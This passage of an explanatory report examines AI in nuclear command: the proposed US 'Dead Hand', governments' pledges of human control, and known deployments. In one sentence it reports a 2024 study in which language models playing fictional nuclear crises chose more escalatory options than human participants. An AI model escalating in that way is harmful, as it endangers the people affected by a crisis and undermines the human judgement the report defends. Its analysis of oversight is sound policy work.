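| Something can limit the damage from a failure | Yes, routine inspection | Yes before a launch, very little after it |

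Lin does not think anyone can combine these conditions into a single score, but the more of them a task meets, the stronger the case for using AI. A rule-based program for judging warnings would do just as badly in the last column. The conditions therefore help a government decide which tasks to automate, but give it little reason to choose written rules over machine learning when it automates a dangerous one.

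Some learned programs might strengthen human control. The United States continuously evaluates people who work with its nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as drug misuse or financial trouble. Lin suggests that AI could search the large volume of records and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help confirm people's identity before they enter a restricted area, for example by recognising how they walk. If a program flagged someone's records, a supervisor would have time to find out whether it was wrong.

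### AI outside the command system

Machine learning models could influence a nuclear decision even if a government kept them out of its nuclear command system. Chernavskikh and Palayer examine AI in conventional forces, especially programs that help commanders make decisions. These programs may organise information, predict what will happen or recommend actions. All three functions can affect what leaders believe about an enemy before anyone consults a nuclear war plan.

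The Soviet VRYAN program used weights that people had chosen, and it went wrong mainly in inferring American intentions. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect modern systems to have a similar weakness: AI may be good at predictions based on physics, such as where a missile will land, but much worse at inferring an enemy's intentions. An analyst with access to VRYAN could at least have questioned its 40 per cent threshold, but a mistaken assumption would be harder to find in a learned model.

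In a 2024 study, language models playing through fictional nuclear crises often chose more escalatory options than human participants did. The researchers could not establish why the models made those choices. The models are now old, and current ones might choose differently.

AI could also increase the danger by controlling conventional weapons. Lin imagines a system with authority to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If the enemy's nuclear forces used the same satellites, its leaders might think a nuclear attack was beginning. Su and colleagues describe a real case from May 2025, when India struck a Pakistani air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres during an attack with cruise missiles that used AI for guidance and target recognition. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried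 a nuclear warhead. The short flight time would have been a problem with any guidance system, so the case is better evidence of the danger of mixing conventional and nuclear targets than of AI.

Nobody has measured whether these uses are more dangerous than AI inside nuclear command. They may well be harder to control, because armed forces have strong reasons to adopt them and a promise about nuclear launch decisions does not cover them.

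### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a US counterpart to Perimeter in the War on the Rocks article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were reducing warning time, and that a president might soon have too little time to decide. They suggested that the United States might therefore need an AI-based system, with responses settled in advance, that could detect an attack, decide what to do and direct the nuclear forces.

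The proposal combines the two approaches. People would choose the responses beforehand, as they do with rules, and AI would judge whether the conditions for them had been met. That judgement is what went wrong in the Cold War false alarms, and a learned model would have no real attacks to learn from. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, whereas a system meant to compensate for short warning times might have to act before any warhead landed.

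Luke O'Brien rejected the idea in the same magazine the following month, in *Whither Skynet? An American "Dead Hand" Should Remain a Dead Issue*. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told a conference that he strongly supported AI in defence, except in nuclear command and control. Lowther and McGiffin renewed their case in 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

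Their argument depends on whether the United States could still retaliate if the president waited. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect that, despite advances in AI, important parts of the retaliatory forces of technologically advanced nuclear states would survive a first strike in the near term. If they are right, a president who doubted a warning could usually wait without losing the ability to retaliate. Su and colleagues, however, cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which warned that AI and better sensors could make American missile submarines easier to find. The report recommended mobile land-based missiles, which would protect the ability to retaliate without automating the decision. Lin also mentions removing the silo-based missiles, so that nobody would need to launch them quickly to avoid losing them.

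Lin writes that no one has seriously proposed having a computer make the actual decision to launch. Lowther and McGiffin's article looks like an exception, unless the president's advance instructions count as the decision. One judge in the Johnson case suggested they might.

### What governments have promised

US Strategic Command's 2025 policy is to use more AI while keeping it subordinate to human authority. The command intends to use machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Mishra and Reiner contrast this policy with the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which did not mention AI directly.

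Other governments have made similar promises, but they do not all cover the same decisions. The table draws on Lin, Su and colleagues, and three reports of later events: the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), and WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

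| Date | Who | What people should control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | United States, United Kingdom and France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out leaders' decisions on nuclear use |
| September 2024 | France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom, the United States and others | Nuclear decision-making |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
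| October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2026 | The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons, with a warning about AI in command and early warning |

The General Assembly adopted its resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, as did Russia, Israel and North Korea. The three Western governments had already promised human control in almost equally broad terms. They may have objected to other countries demanding it, or to the resolution's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the ban treaty's conference in December 2026.

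Chernavskikh and Palayer report that just over half of the nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised human control by mid-2025, and India has since endorsed the principle. Russia is not among the governments in the table, although Su and colleagues report broad agreement among Russian experts that people should remain central to decisions on nuclear use.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a US Senate committee's draft defence bill would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would not prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The House passed its own defence bill in July 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version that month in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next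 Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *Industry Groups 'Urge' Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reported in November that lawmakers still aimed to pass a negotiated final version.

The Senate committee's ban, if enacted, might not cover a launch trigger that followed fixed rules. Under the Defense Science Board's definition, such a device is automated, not autonomous, and many people would not call it AI. The ban would have to clearly cover if–then equipment to rule out an American version of the trigger Surikov said he had designed for Perimeter.

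An existing law may also miss some important systems. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, and defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A program that advised a few dozen warning officers could fall below that number.

The promises also do not specify how much a person must be able to do. Lin describes a chain in which AI processes all the satellite and radar data and sends the national leader a confident recommendation. A person would still be in the loop but would have no other information to judge it by. At the September 2026 hearing, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn made the same objection to military AI in general: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control".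 They have no fixed definition, but they at least make governments consider what the person is supposed to contribute.

### What is known to be in service

There is little public evidence about AI in nuclear command today. Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody outside government knew how any country used AI for any specific nuclear command task. Mishra and Reiner write that expert systems in nuclear command have improved performance and sped up decisions, but they do not identify any such system.

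| Claim | Evidence | How far it is established |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based programs detect launches and send reports to people | Official histories and audits of American warning systems | Well established |
| NORAD uses a program called Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 sensors | NORAD's own reports, cited by Mishra and Reiner | Established, but its part in nuclear missile warning is unclear |
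| Learned models are part of the main US nuclear command systems | In 2025 Strategic Command described a gap still to bridge before adopting them | Not established; the statement implies that they were not yet part of them |
| China uses AI in its growing early-warning network | Su and colleagues found no direct link | Not established |
| Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will operate autonomously | Reports cited by Chernavskikh and Palayer | Reported |

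Outsiders would have trouble checking a government's promise to keep learned models out of nuclear command, and just as much trouble checking a promise to use only written rules. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines under construction, but they cannot show what program a computer is running. Lin thinks even inspectors inside a command post would need to see the running code, and a government could disguise the code's purpose.
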